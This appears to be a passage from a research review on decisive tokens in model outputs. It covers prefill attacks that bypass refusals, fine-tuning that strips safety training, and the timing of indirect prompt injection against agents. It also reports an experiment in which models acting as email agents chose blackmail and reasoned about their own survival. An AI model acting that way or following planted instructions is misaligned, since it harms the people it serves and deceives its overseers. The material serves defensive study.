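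To train Phi-4, the researchers turned each pivotal position into a training example. The prompt was the text up to that point, and the two replies were single tokens, one that raised V and one that lowered it. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO usually compares whole answers, but a correct answer can contain a token that lowered V before the model recovered, and training on the whole answer would reward that token too. The researchers used only questions with a starting V between 0.2 and 0.8, since pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard.

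Training that targeted single tokens raised Phi-4's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3% to 53.6%, and on the MATH benchmark from 77.1% to 80.5%. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 66.2% to 63.0%. Training on pairs of whole answers alone gave 52.4% on GPQA and 77.6% on MATH. The two training sets differed in size and content, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap in scores came from targeting single tokens.

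Abdin and colleagues also found that many pivotal tokens are not mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could multiply both sides of an equation by each denominator in turn or cross-multiply directly. Both methods are valid, but the model was more likely to reach the right answer by cross-multiplying. A person looking for the first error in a failed solution would miss such a choice.

### Forking tokens

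In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked whether single tokens can change the outcome of a text, for better or worse. They tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model first wrote an answer by always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, the researchers took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations after each one. A second model extracted the final answers. The researchers weighted these answers by the probability of each token to get a distribution of final answers, o_t, at every position t.

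They reduced this to a single curve, the distance between the current distribution and the one at the start:

y_t = ‖o_t − o_0‖

A statistical model then fitted the curve with straight segments and estimated the probability of a break at each token. An answer counted as having a change point if the evidence favoured at least one break by more than nine to one.

The researchers also calculated how easily the model could have left its path. Let h_t be the total probability, at position t, of tokens that would have led to a very different distribution of final answers. The chance that the model gets through the whole answer without choosing any of them is

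S = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T)

| Task | Answers with a change point | Average S |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (mathematics, multiple choice) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (mathematics, open answer) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
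| StoryCloze (short stories) | 7% | 0.27 |

In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations resampled before token 34 most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and nearly every continuation from then on ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year.

Other forks occurred at tokens that carry almost no meaning. In a problem about electricity use, the likely final answer changed depending on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". The parenthesis only introduced information that the solution did not need. A possible reason comes from *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which found that language models fall back on common tokens when the context gives little guidance, and punctuation marks are the most common tokens. A parenthesis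 may therefore appear where the model is still uncertain about what comes next.

The two columns of the table support different ways of spreading checks. The change points suggest that some answers depend on a few tokens. But S was low in every task, including CoinFlip, where no answer had a change point. In most answers S declined gradually, though in some of these it also fell steeply at a few tokens. A small constant risk, as in Ord's model, is enough to produce the gradual decline. If unusual tokens that would change the outcome have a combined probability of 1.5% at each of 100 positions, S is 0.22.

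Estimates from thirty continuations are noisy, with a standard error of about 0.09 when V is 0.5, so some apparent forks could be sampling error. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) checked this with two open models of 8 billion parameters and 100 multiple-choice questions, drawing 200 continuations for each likely token, and 1,000 on a few questions. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, apart from sudden changes at a few forks. The remaining jitter was inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as sampling error should be. Most of the movement in a curve based on few samples is therefore noise, though the few sharp forks are real.

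Because the curve is smooth, Bigelow and colleagues can get about the same accuracy near forks from a quarter of the samples. They first divide the curve at its apparent forks and then average neighbouring positions within each segment. This smoothing stopped helping when forks were large. With 30 continuations per likely token, widening the sampling interval from 4 tokens to 16 more than doubled the error near forks, and at 16 the method effectively missed the fork.

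### Cliff tokens

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked only at drops in V and set a threshold that allows for sampling error. They tested seven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (school arithmetic), 100 from MATH500 and 30 from the AIME 2025 competition. The researchers then ran 64 rollouts from every token in all 1,610 solutions, stopping early only if V had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row.

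A token is a cliff if

V₁ − V₂ > 0.1 + 1.645 × √( V₁(1 − V₁)/64 + V₂(1 − V₂)/64 )

where V₁ is the estimate before the token and V₂ the estimate after it. The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. In one AIME solution, V fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at a single token. The standard error is √(0.2139/64 + 0.2244/64) = 0.083, so the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083 = 0.236. The drop was 0.35, which makes the token a cliff. The threshold varies with V:

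| V before | V after | Drop | Threshold | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.236 | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.242 | no |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.182 | yes |

The researchers found 709 cliffs in 358 of the solutions. In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. After "2 * 2 *" it wrote 7 instead of 3, and V dropped sharply. The model went on to factorise the number as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13 and gave the wrong answer.

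To test whether cliffs cause failures, Ko and colleagues took each failed solution that contained a cliff and ran new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff token. Across 21 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the model succeeded in 60% of attempts from before the cliff and 23% from after it, a difference of 37 points (95% confidence interval 23 to 50). With 64 attempts per solution, it succeeded at least once from before the cliff in all 21 solutions, but from after the cliff in only 86% of them. The cliff threshold makes at least one success in all 21 almost certain, because V must be at least 0.18 before any cliff, and 64 attempts at that success rate almost never all fail.

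Restarting before the cliff also worked much better than restarting just before the point of no return, which an earlier definition places at the token where V reaches zero and after which it stays below 0.05. Most of a solution's chance of success has usually gone before that token. Across all of Llama-3.1-8B's failed GSM1K solutions, restarts from before the first cliff succeeded 43% of the time on average, compared with 12% from before the point of no return, counting solutions that lacked the relevant token as zero. The cliff restarts did better in 18 of 19 comparable combinations of model and benchmark.

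Of the solutions with at least one cliff, 32.4% still reached the right answer (51.5% for the largest Qwen model). In the AIME solution above, V later fell from 0.44 to 0.16 at a second cliff, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Neither cliff was at the arithmetic error.

### Types of cliff, and false cliffs

Ko and colleagues sorted the cliffs by how certain the model was. They measured certainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, with a cut-off of 0.056, the entropy when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. A deterministic cliff is a token that the model was almost sure to write. An uncertain cliff is the model's first choice where other tokens were also plausible. A sampled-off cliff is a less likely token that the random draw picked instead of the model's first choice.

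| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 36% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 25% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 25% | 53% |

In both families, larger models had a larger share of deterministic cliffs and a smaller share of sampled-off ones. Ko and colleagues conclude that larger models' errors come less from unlucky sampling and more from confident choices.

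That conclusion is hard to square with the fact that V before a token is the average of its possible values afterwards. If the model writes a particular token with probability p, and V_other is the average success probability after all the alternatives, then

V₁ = p × V₂ + (1 − p) × V_other

and so

V₁ − V₂ = (1 − p)(V_other − V₂) ≤ 1 − p

A token with a probability of 99% can lower V by at most 0.01, but a token counts as a cliff only if the measured drop is at least 0.18. The deterministic cliffs, which make up about 29% of the total, must therefore come from sampling error or some technical difference between the two sets of rollouts. Sampling error could plausibly produce this many. If V stays at 0.5, roughly three tokens in a thousand will exceed the threshold by chance, and the researchers tested every token in 1,610 solutions.

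The new rollouts support this reading. If the measured drops were accurate, the success rates before and after the first cliff would differ by at least 18 points on average. They differed by less in 10 of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark, and by only 2 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM1K. Sampling error should also affect uncertain and sampled-off tokens. If it affects all tokens equally often, roughly 40% of cliffs are false, ranging from about 12% for the smallest Llama model to 70% for the largest Qwen. The share may be higher in larger models because they have fewer real cliffs. Because false cliffs do no harm, they also inflate the 32.4% recovery rate.

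Models make confident errors, but this method cannot locate them. If a model is certain to make a mistake ten lines later, V is already low and does not change when the model makes the mistake.

The evidence for sampled-off cliffs is much stronger. In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens that were not the model's first choice made up about 5% of the text and 53% of the cliffs. When Ko and colleagues replaced the 17 sampled-off cliffs of Qwen3-8B with the model's first choice, V rose in 15 cases. A supervisor who can see token probabilities could flag these positions with little computation. Always taking the model's first choice would avoid sampled-off cliffs but not uncertain ones.

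### Training on cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues also used cliffs as training data, in a method they call Cliff-DPO. They searched for cliffs in solutions to the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, another set of school arithmetic problems. At each one they tried the model's ten most likely tokens, ran 64 rollouts after each, and paired the cliff token with every alternative that did not cause a cliff. Training then minimised

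−log σ( β log[π(good)/π₀(good)] − β log[π(bad)/π₀(bad)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good token becomes more likely and the bad token less likely, relative to the original model.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | Original | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
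|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% | 82.1% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Deterministic cliffs helped least, as expected if they are mostly noise, but they also supplied the fewest training tokens. When the researchers cut all three sets to the same size, the uncertain and sampled-off sets still did better for two of the models, but Llama-3.2-1B did best on GSM8K with the deterministic set. Part of the improvement may therefore come from extra training on arithmetic text, regardless of which tokens it targets. On the much harder AIME problems, none of the sets clearly improved the Llama models, which solved fewer than 1% before and after training.

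Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.6% on GSM8K after training on 20,848 uncertain cliff tokens, and 84.7% with a rival method that adjusted 3.2 million tokens spread over whole answers. The rival method did better on GSM1K, by 81.7% to 79.6%. This is fairly good evidence that much of the useful training signal comes from a small part of a text.

### Which sentences matter

Tokens are awkward for a human supervisor, who reads sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled the sentences of a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. The researchers ran 100 rollouts from just before each sentence and 100 from just after it.

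A rollout from just before a sentence often begins with the same idea in other words, and comparing such rollouts with the original would make the sentence look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only rollouts in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, as judged by a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. They then measured

importance = KL( answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence )

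KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If all wrong answers are the same, and 70% of answers are correct with a different sentence but 30% with the original, the original sentence's importance is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.34. Swapping the two percentages also gives 0.34, so a sentence that makes the correct answer more likely can score as high as one that makes it less likely.

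Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack scored highest, while calculations and recalled facts scored lower. Calculations had ranked first in an older test, in which the model is interrupted after each sentence and has to answer immediately. Its answer changes once it has done the calculation, but it would usually have done the same calculation anyway, because an earlier sentence had set the method. For a supervisor, this suggests reading the plans more closely than the arithmetic, though the evidence comes from 20 solutions by one model.

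### Ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a problem with this measure. A model may leave an idea out of one sentence and return to it a few sentences later. The original sentence then seems unimportant, although the idea may be essential.

Researchers studied a scenario in which a model, acting as an agent with access to a company's emails, can blackmail an employee. They collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. If the idea in a deleted sentence reappeared, they resampled from the point where it reappeared, and repeated this until the idea no longer came back. The number of attempts this took is the idea's resilience. They then recalculated each sentence's importance using only rollouts in which its idea never returned.

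By the original measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. After the correction, sentences that formed a plan stood out, such as one proposing an email that threatened to expose an affair. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models added these statements as justifications rather than acting on them. A monitor that searched for alarming talk of survival would therefore miss the planning sentences, which had more effect on the decision.

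The corrected measure also has a weakness, because rollouts in which an idea never returns may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, the model may have stopped considering blackmail for an unrelated reason and so not returned to the plan. This selection effect could account for some of the importance assigned to planning sentences.

Resilience also affects whether an intervention works. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by the researchers or taken from other chains of thought changed the blackmail rate very little on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point worked much better, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model showed no visible reaction to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of its own. So a correction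 at the right moment may still fail if its wording doesn't fit the model's reasoning.

A third experiment found that a misleading hint influenced a model's answers gradually, with no decisive moment. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. They picked 40 chains of thought that ended with the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model the first few sentences of each chain, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with one more sentence each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the chain. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A supervisor who checked only the most important-looking sentence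 would therefore find little wrong with it.

### Finding the token in time

All of these methods identify a decisive token only after the model has written it, and they require a lot of computation. Scanning a solution of T tokens with N rollouts at each position generates about NT²/2 tokens, because each rollout has to finish the solution. For 1,000 tokens and 64 rollouts, that is 32 million tokens. The cliff-token experiments used 4,047 A100 GPU-hours, an average of about two and a half hours per solution, and seven and a half for the long AIME solutions.

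Sampling less often does not solve the problem. When Ko and colleagues estimated V only at every fourth token, they found 41% of the cliffs. They attribute this to drops that reverse within a few tokens, which the halving search can also miss. False cliffs would produce the same pattern, since an estimate that is too low by chance looks like a drop followed by an immediate recovery. Rollouts also require a way to recognise success. An arithmetic answer is easy to check automatically, but a supervisor watching an agent write a report or negotiate a purchase has no correct answer to compare against.

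A token's position in the text is a poor guide to whether resampling it will change the answer. In GPT-3.5's answers, LastLetter had the most early forks, HotpotQA and GSM8K had most of theirs in the middle, and MMLU had many near the end. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved GSM8K problems almost equally often after any of its 20 most likely first tokens, although their probabilities differed enormously. The opening words do, however, largely decide whether a model refuses a harmful request.

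Token probabilities are more useful, mainly for ruling positions out. Because a token with probability p can lower V by at most 1 − p, a supervisor can ignore every token that the model was nearly certain to write. In the cliff-token experiments, these tokens would make up 64% to 78% of the text. The limit does not apply to tokens that an outsider forces on the model. High uncertainty also does not mean that the choice of token matters. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 positions from the most uncertain 5% in solutions by a small Qwen model, with 128 rollouts after each token that had a probability of at least 1%. The best and worst tokens at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points at only a tenth of positions. Much of this difference could be sampling error, since five equally good tokens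 would show a gap of about 10 points if V were 0.5 and 6 points if it were 0.9.

Yang and colleagues trained simple linear predictors on the model's internal activity. Before the model had written any of what followed, these predictors ranked the candidate tokens better than chance and better than the model's own probabilities did. Using them to choose tokens during writing also raised the success rate. For whole sentences, Bogdan and colleagues found that the model attends more to important sentences when writing later text, but the correlation with importance was only 0.22, and a supervisor would have to wait for that later text. A real-time detector therefore seems possible, though so far only for small models whose internals are open to inspection. None of these experiments used a current frontier model.

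## Experiments that fix the opening words of a reply

To study refusals, researchers ask a model for something harmful, write the first words of its reply themselves, and let the model continue. This is called prefilling. Because the model is always exposed to the forced words, the attack success rate measures only its susceptibility to them. An attack usually counts as successful if another language model judges the reply harmful.

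### Why a refusal depends on its first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares chat models, which are trained to refuse harmful requests, with their base models, which have only learned to predict text. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusals 96% of the time. When the researchers started the base model's replies with a refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

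Safety training could therefore take a shortcut and change little except the opening. To check whether it had, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and measured, at each position k,

D_k = KL( chat model's next token ‖ base model's next token ), given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer

In both the Llama and Gemma models tested, the chat model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

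The training data help to explain this. People who write example replies almost never start to give harmful instructions and then refuse. When training instead scores the model's own replies, a model that has learned to refuse rarely begins a reply harmfully, so training hardly ever penalises what comes after a harmful opening.

Suppose, for example, that a base model starts a harmful answer 60% of the time and continues it 95% of the time once it has started, so 57% of its replies are harmful. Training cuts the first figure to 1% but doesn't change the second. Fewer than 1% of replies are now harmful, and the model looks safe. But if an outsider supplies the harmful opening, the model continues it 95% of the time, the same as before training.

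The measured effect was smaller but still large, and most of it came from the first five tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful replies without a supplied opening, but it did so in 42.1% of cases with five harmful tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with 40.

### Other weaknesses with the same cause

Qi and colleagues used this finding to explain several attacks that don't supply an opening. Some add a string of characters to the request and adjust it automatically until the model is likely to begin by agreeing. Attackers optimise only for the opening words because the rest of the reply tends to follow from them. A cruder attack samples many replies with more randomness. In the hypothetical example, even 100 samples with ordinary randomness would give about a 60% chance of at least one harmful reply.

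Safety training is also easy to undo with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens changed most, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. They then tried a loss that restrains each token separately:

loss_t = −(2/β_t) log σ( β_t log[π(y_t)/π₀(y_t)] )

The symbols mean the same as in Cliff-DPO, with the chat model as the original, but β depends on the token's position. With a larger β_t, a token's training weight falls faster as the token becomes more likely. If a token is four times as likely as before, its weight falls to 0.12 when β_t is 2, but only to 0.93 when β_t is 0.1. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9%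 under ordinary fine-tuning. Restraining the first five tokens was enough to preserve most refusals, at least when the model wrote its own opening.

To counter attacks that supply a reply's opening words, the researchers trained the model on recovery examples, in which a reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. After training on 256 such examples mixed with ordinary tasks, the success rate of these attacks fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The success rate of attacks that optimise the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and the model remained almost as helpful on ordinary requests.

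### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

These results could mean that early tokens are unusually vulnerable, or that every position is vulnerable and training has protected only the first few. An experimenter has to disturb the reply at later positions to tell which explanation is right.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) cut off a refusal at a random point, added the beginning of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training: on ordinary refusals, on recovery from harmful openings, and on recovery from harmful text inserted into a refusal. For the third kind, they tried inserting the harmful text at 32 positions in each example and trained on the one where the model most strongly favoured continuing it.

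| Attack success rate | 25 tokens at the start | 25 tokens inside a refusal | 100 tokens at the start | 100 tokens inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from openings | 3.8% | 18.4% | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from insertions | 6.5% | 2.7% | 21.2% | 5.9% |

With ordinary training, harmful text worked as well inside a refusal as at the start of a reply, so the preceding refusal gave no protection. This is strong evidence for the second explanation. After the model was trained to recover from harmful openings, 25 tokens of harmful text were almost five times as likely to work inside a refusal as at the start, although the training still blocked about three-quarters of the insertions that would otherwise have worked. One limitation is that the inserted text was always the beginning of a harmful answer, so the model may have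 treated it as the start of a new reply. The averages also don't show whether some late positions are worse than others.

Lyu and colleagues explain the shortcut through the training signal. For the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 5% and 0.01 for one at 99%. The later words of a refusal are easy to predict from its opening, so training changes them little. The proof assumes that the base model is almost certain of each late token, but in their measurements on two Llama models the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. That leaves a considerable push, so the theory probably explains only part of the effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that later positions get a weaker signal,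 partly because early tokens influence every prediction that follows.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) started small open models' replies with an agreeable opening, then strengthened the models' internal signal for harm over different parts of the reply. This restored refusals in 42% of cases when applied over the first half, but in only 6% when applied over the second half, even at double strength. The reply was only the supplied opening plus 18 tokens, so the second half began about ten tokens in. The experiment shows that an intervention to restore refusal has to come quickly, but it doesn't test an attack that comes late.

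Kwon also tested a base model with no safety training. Blocking the model's access to the opening while it wrote the next few tokens cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of access to other text had no effect. So a supplied opening works mainly through a model's general tendency to continue a text consistently, and that tendency is present throughout the reply.

The start of a reply therefore matters mainly because the model normally decides there whether to refuse. Without interference, a reply that begins as a refusal rarely turns harmful later. A supervisor who checks only the opening will catch most harmful replies that arise without interference, but an attacker who can insert text later doesn't need to attack the opening.

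### Checks throughout a long reply

Recovery training also becomes less effective as the harmful opening gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens, taken from harmful answers by a model the researchers had fine-tuned to comply. Models with ordinary safety training almost never refused after long openings. Models with recovery training refused about 40% of the time at 500 tokens, although one, Gemma-2-9B, refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a reply that turned harmless without such a phrase would have counted as a failure.

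The researchers' defence uses the hidden marker that opens the assistant's turn. Models learn to refuse straight after this marker. When the researchers insert it again partway through a copy of the reply, the model often refuses, even if it was just writing harmful text. In one version, the system does this every 100 tokens, generates up to 20 more tokens, and stops the real reply if a refusal appears. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time after 500-token openings.

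The other version uses a linear classifier on the model's internal state at the inserted marker to decide whether the reply is harmful. It stopped nearly all harmful replies at every length tested and raised few false alarms on ordinary tasks. It still worked after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, whereas 50 steps cut the refusal rate of a model with recovery training from 90% to 10% after 100-token openings. The internal signal became clearer as the reply went on, so the best time to recognise harm may come after the model commits to it.

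Each classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds, so a supervisor can check at regular intervals and has little reason to save checks for particular moments. The operator must control the software and have access to the model's internals. A few harmful tokens may still reach the user before the reply stops.

### Backup signals for refusal

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to make refusal less dependent on any one internal signal. In many models, researchers can find a direction in the internal activity that controls refusal, and removing it makes the model comply. Coalson and Hong find such a direction, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this ten times and remove all the directions found so far in each round:

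h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is the model's internal state at one position, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The name comes from engineering, where a fail-closed system blocks an action when one of its parts breaks.

Over five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three models ended at or below 5.5%, but Llama3-8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% and accounts for about 17 of the remaining 21.7 points. Yet Llama3-8B had learned to refuse without the ten directions, since only 1% of plain harmful requests succeeded when Coalson and Hong removed all ten. Backup signals for refusing a request evidently don't guarantee that a model will abandon a harmful reply. The method targets attacks made through the request and does not train models on supplied openings.

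Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the two ideas in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. During training, they removed the refusal direction at random layers and positions and taught the model to recover from openings of 20 to 25 tokens. Attack success fell by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack.

Training can also move the decisive moment. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request, then writes a token that records its decision. The trained and untrained models differed most around that token. Overwriting the recorded decision still made replies safer or less safe, so an attacker who could write there could make replies less safe.

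### Tests on newer models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models that anyone can download, using 23 kinds of supplied opening. All were vulnerable, and larger models were generally no safer. Among recent large models, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, was more robust, but 75% of requests still succeeded with at least one opening. These figures allow for many attempts at each request. The 75% figure counts a request as broken if any of 115 attempts succeeds, and a 4% chance of success per attempt would be enough to break 99% of requests.

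Companies that keep their models on their own servers can refuse supplied openings. Anthropic's interface has done so since Claude 4.6, according to Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro. This removes an outsider's easiest way to steer the model but does not make the model less susceptible. Anthropic reports that its later model Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to supplied text than Sonnet 4.6, although it did better on most other measures of alignment.

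Newer models can also detect that they did not write the text, which makes these experiments harder to interpret. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 reasoning that favoured the option it normally rejects in harmless choices, such as between two kinds of video game. It returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time, often without identifying the reasoning as inserted. When they gave it records of an agent misbehaving and later asked who had written them, it denied writing 88% of them. That figure may overstate its ability to recognise text it did not write, because the test included no records that it had written, and because its successor, Opus 4.6, denied producing most of its own successful coding runs in another test.

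A model that resists a supplied opening because the text seems foreign may still follow a harmful opening it wrote itself. The blackmail experiments of Macar and colleagues are consistent with this: sentences from the model's own reasoning influenced it more than sentences written by researchers. Tests that supply the opening may therefore make newer models look safer than they are when they begin a harmful reply themselves.

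### When the first move is a tool call

An agent's turn can begin with an action instead of a sentence. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions by searching. The trained models refused plain harmful requests about as often as the originals did. The researchers then made the models search before they could refuse, either by supplying the start of the reply or by asking for a search.

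The original models often searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of a crime, and then stopped. The trained models tended to run a series of harmful searches. A judge's safety score for searches by the trained Qwen models was up to 68.6% lower than for the originals. Searches made before a refusal were much more harmful than those made after one. But the trained models still ran harmful searches when the researchers supplied a refusal followed by the start of a search, much as Lyu and colleagues' chat models abandoned a refusal midway.

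A supervisor therefore can't treat a refusal at the start of an agent's turn as evidence that the next action is safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest running their internal check right before each tool call, but they did not test it on agents.

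## Experiments that vary when an agent meets a planted instruction

Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads. It can work because a language model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the contents of the latest file as one long text, and has no reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should treat only as information.

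Early tests of the attack showed little about timing because they did not vary when the agent met the planted instruction. Rashidi notes that in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, the instruction appeared only in the output of the first tool call. GPT-4 followed it 24% of the time. Several groups have since varied the timing.

### Success at successive tool calls

The 20 scenarios in Rashidi's experiment were office tasks, such as looking up the week's meetings or summarising a financial report. The planted instruction was to cause one of five kinds of harm: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, granting access rights or deleting data. Each task had a sequence of three tools, but Rashidi tested positions up to a fifth call. An attack succeeded only if the agent took an action that named the attacker's target, such as sending an email to the attacker's address. No agent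 did this without a planted instruction.

| Tool call | GPT-4o-mini met the instruction | Attack succeeded | Success in all 20 trials | Success once met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If susceptibility had stayed at 67% throughout, the drop in exposure alone would have reduced the success rate to 23% at the second and third calls, 13% at the fourth and 3% at the fifth. Most of the decline therefore comes from agents that finished before they reached the instruction. Exposure was the same at the second and third calls, and there were two fewer successes at the third.

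The agent may also have been less susceptible at later calls. Rashidi suggests that an agent that has already read two ordinary results has a firmer idea of its task and is harder to distract. Among trials in which the agent met the instruction, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first call and 6 of 19 at the second to fifth calls combined. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

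Even that overstates the evidence. The agent reached the later calls only in certain tasks, which may be harder to hijack. One of the two successes at the third call came from an agent that skipped ahead and read the instruction sooner. Rashidi also inferred whether an agent had encountered the instruction from the number of tools it called. A programming error kept the instruction from appearing at five combinations of task and position, and if Rashidi counted any of those trials as encounters, the susceptibilities reported for later calls are too low.

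We can infer almost nothing from the zeros at the fourth and fifth calls, because no task needed more than three tools. An agent could meet an instruction at those calls only by making extra calls, which happened in five trials. No successes in five trials is consistent with a true susceptibility as high as 45%.

The four file-leaking tasks went against the general trend. The attack succeeded in two of them at the first call and in three at the second. An agent has to find a file before it can open it, so it reads the text it needs for its answer at the second call. In most of the other tasks, the agent could often answer after one call.

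Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, never followed the instruction at any position. When the instruction was planted at the first tool call, Haiku used no tools in 9 of 20 trials and so never met it. In the other 11, Haiku met the instruction but did not act on it, which is consistent with a true susceptibility of up to about 24%. These 11 trials don't support Rashidi's warning that attacks on Haiku would succeed nearly 60% of the time if it had to use its tools. Haiku's runs were too short to test later positions, since only 18 of its 120 trials involved more than one tool call.

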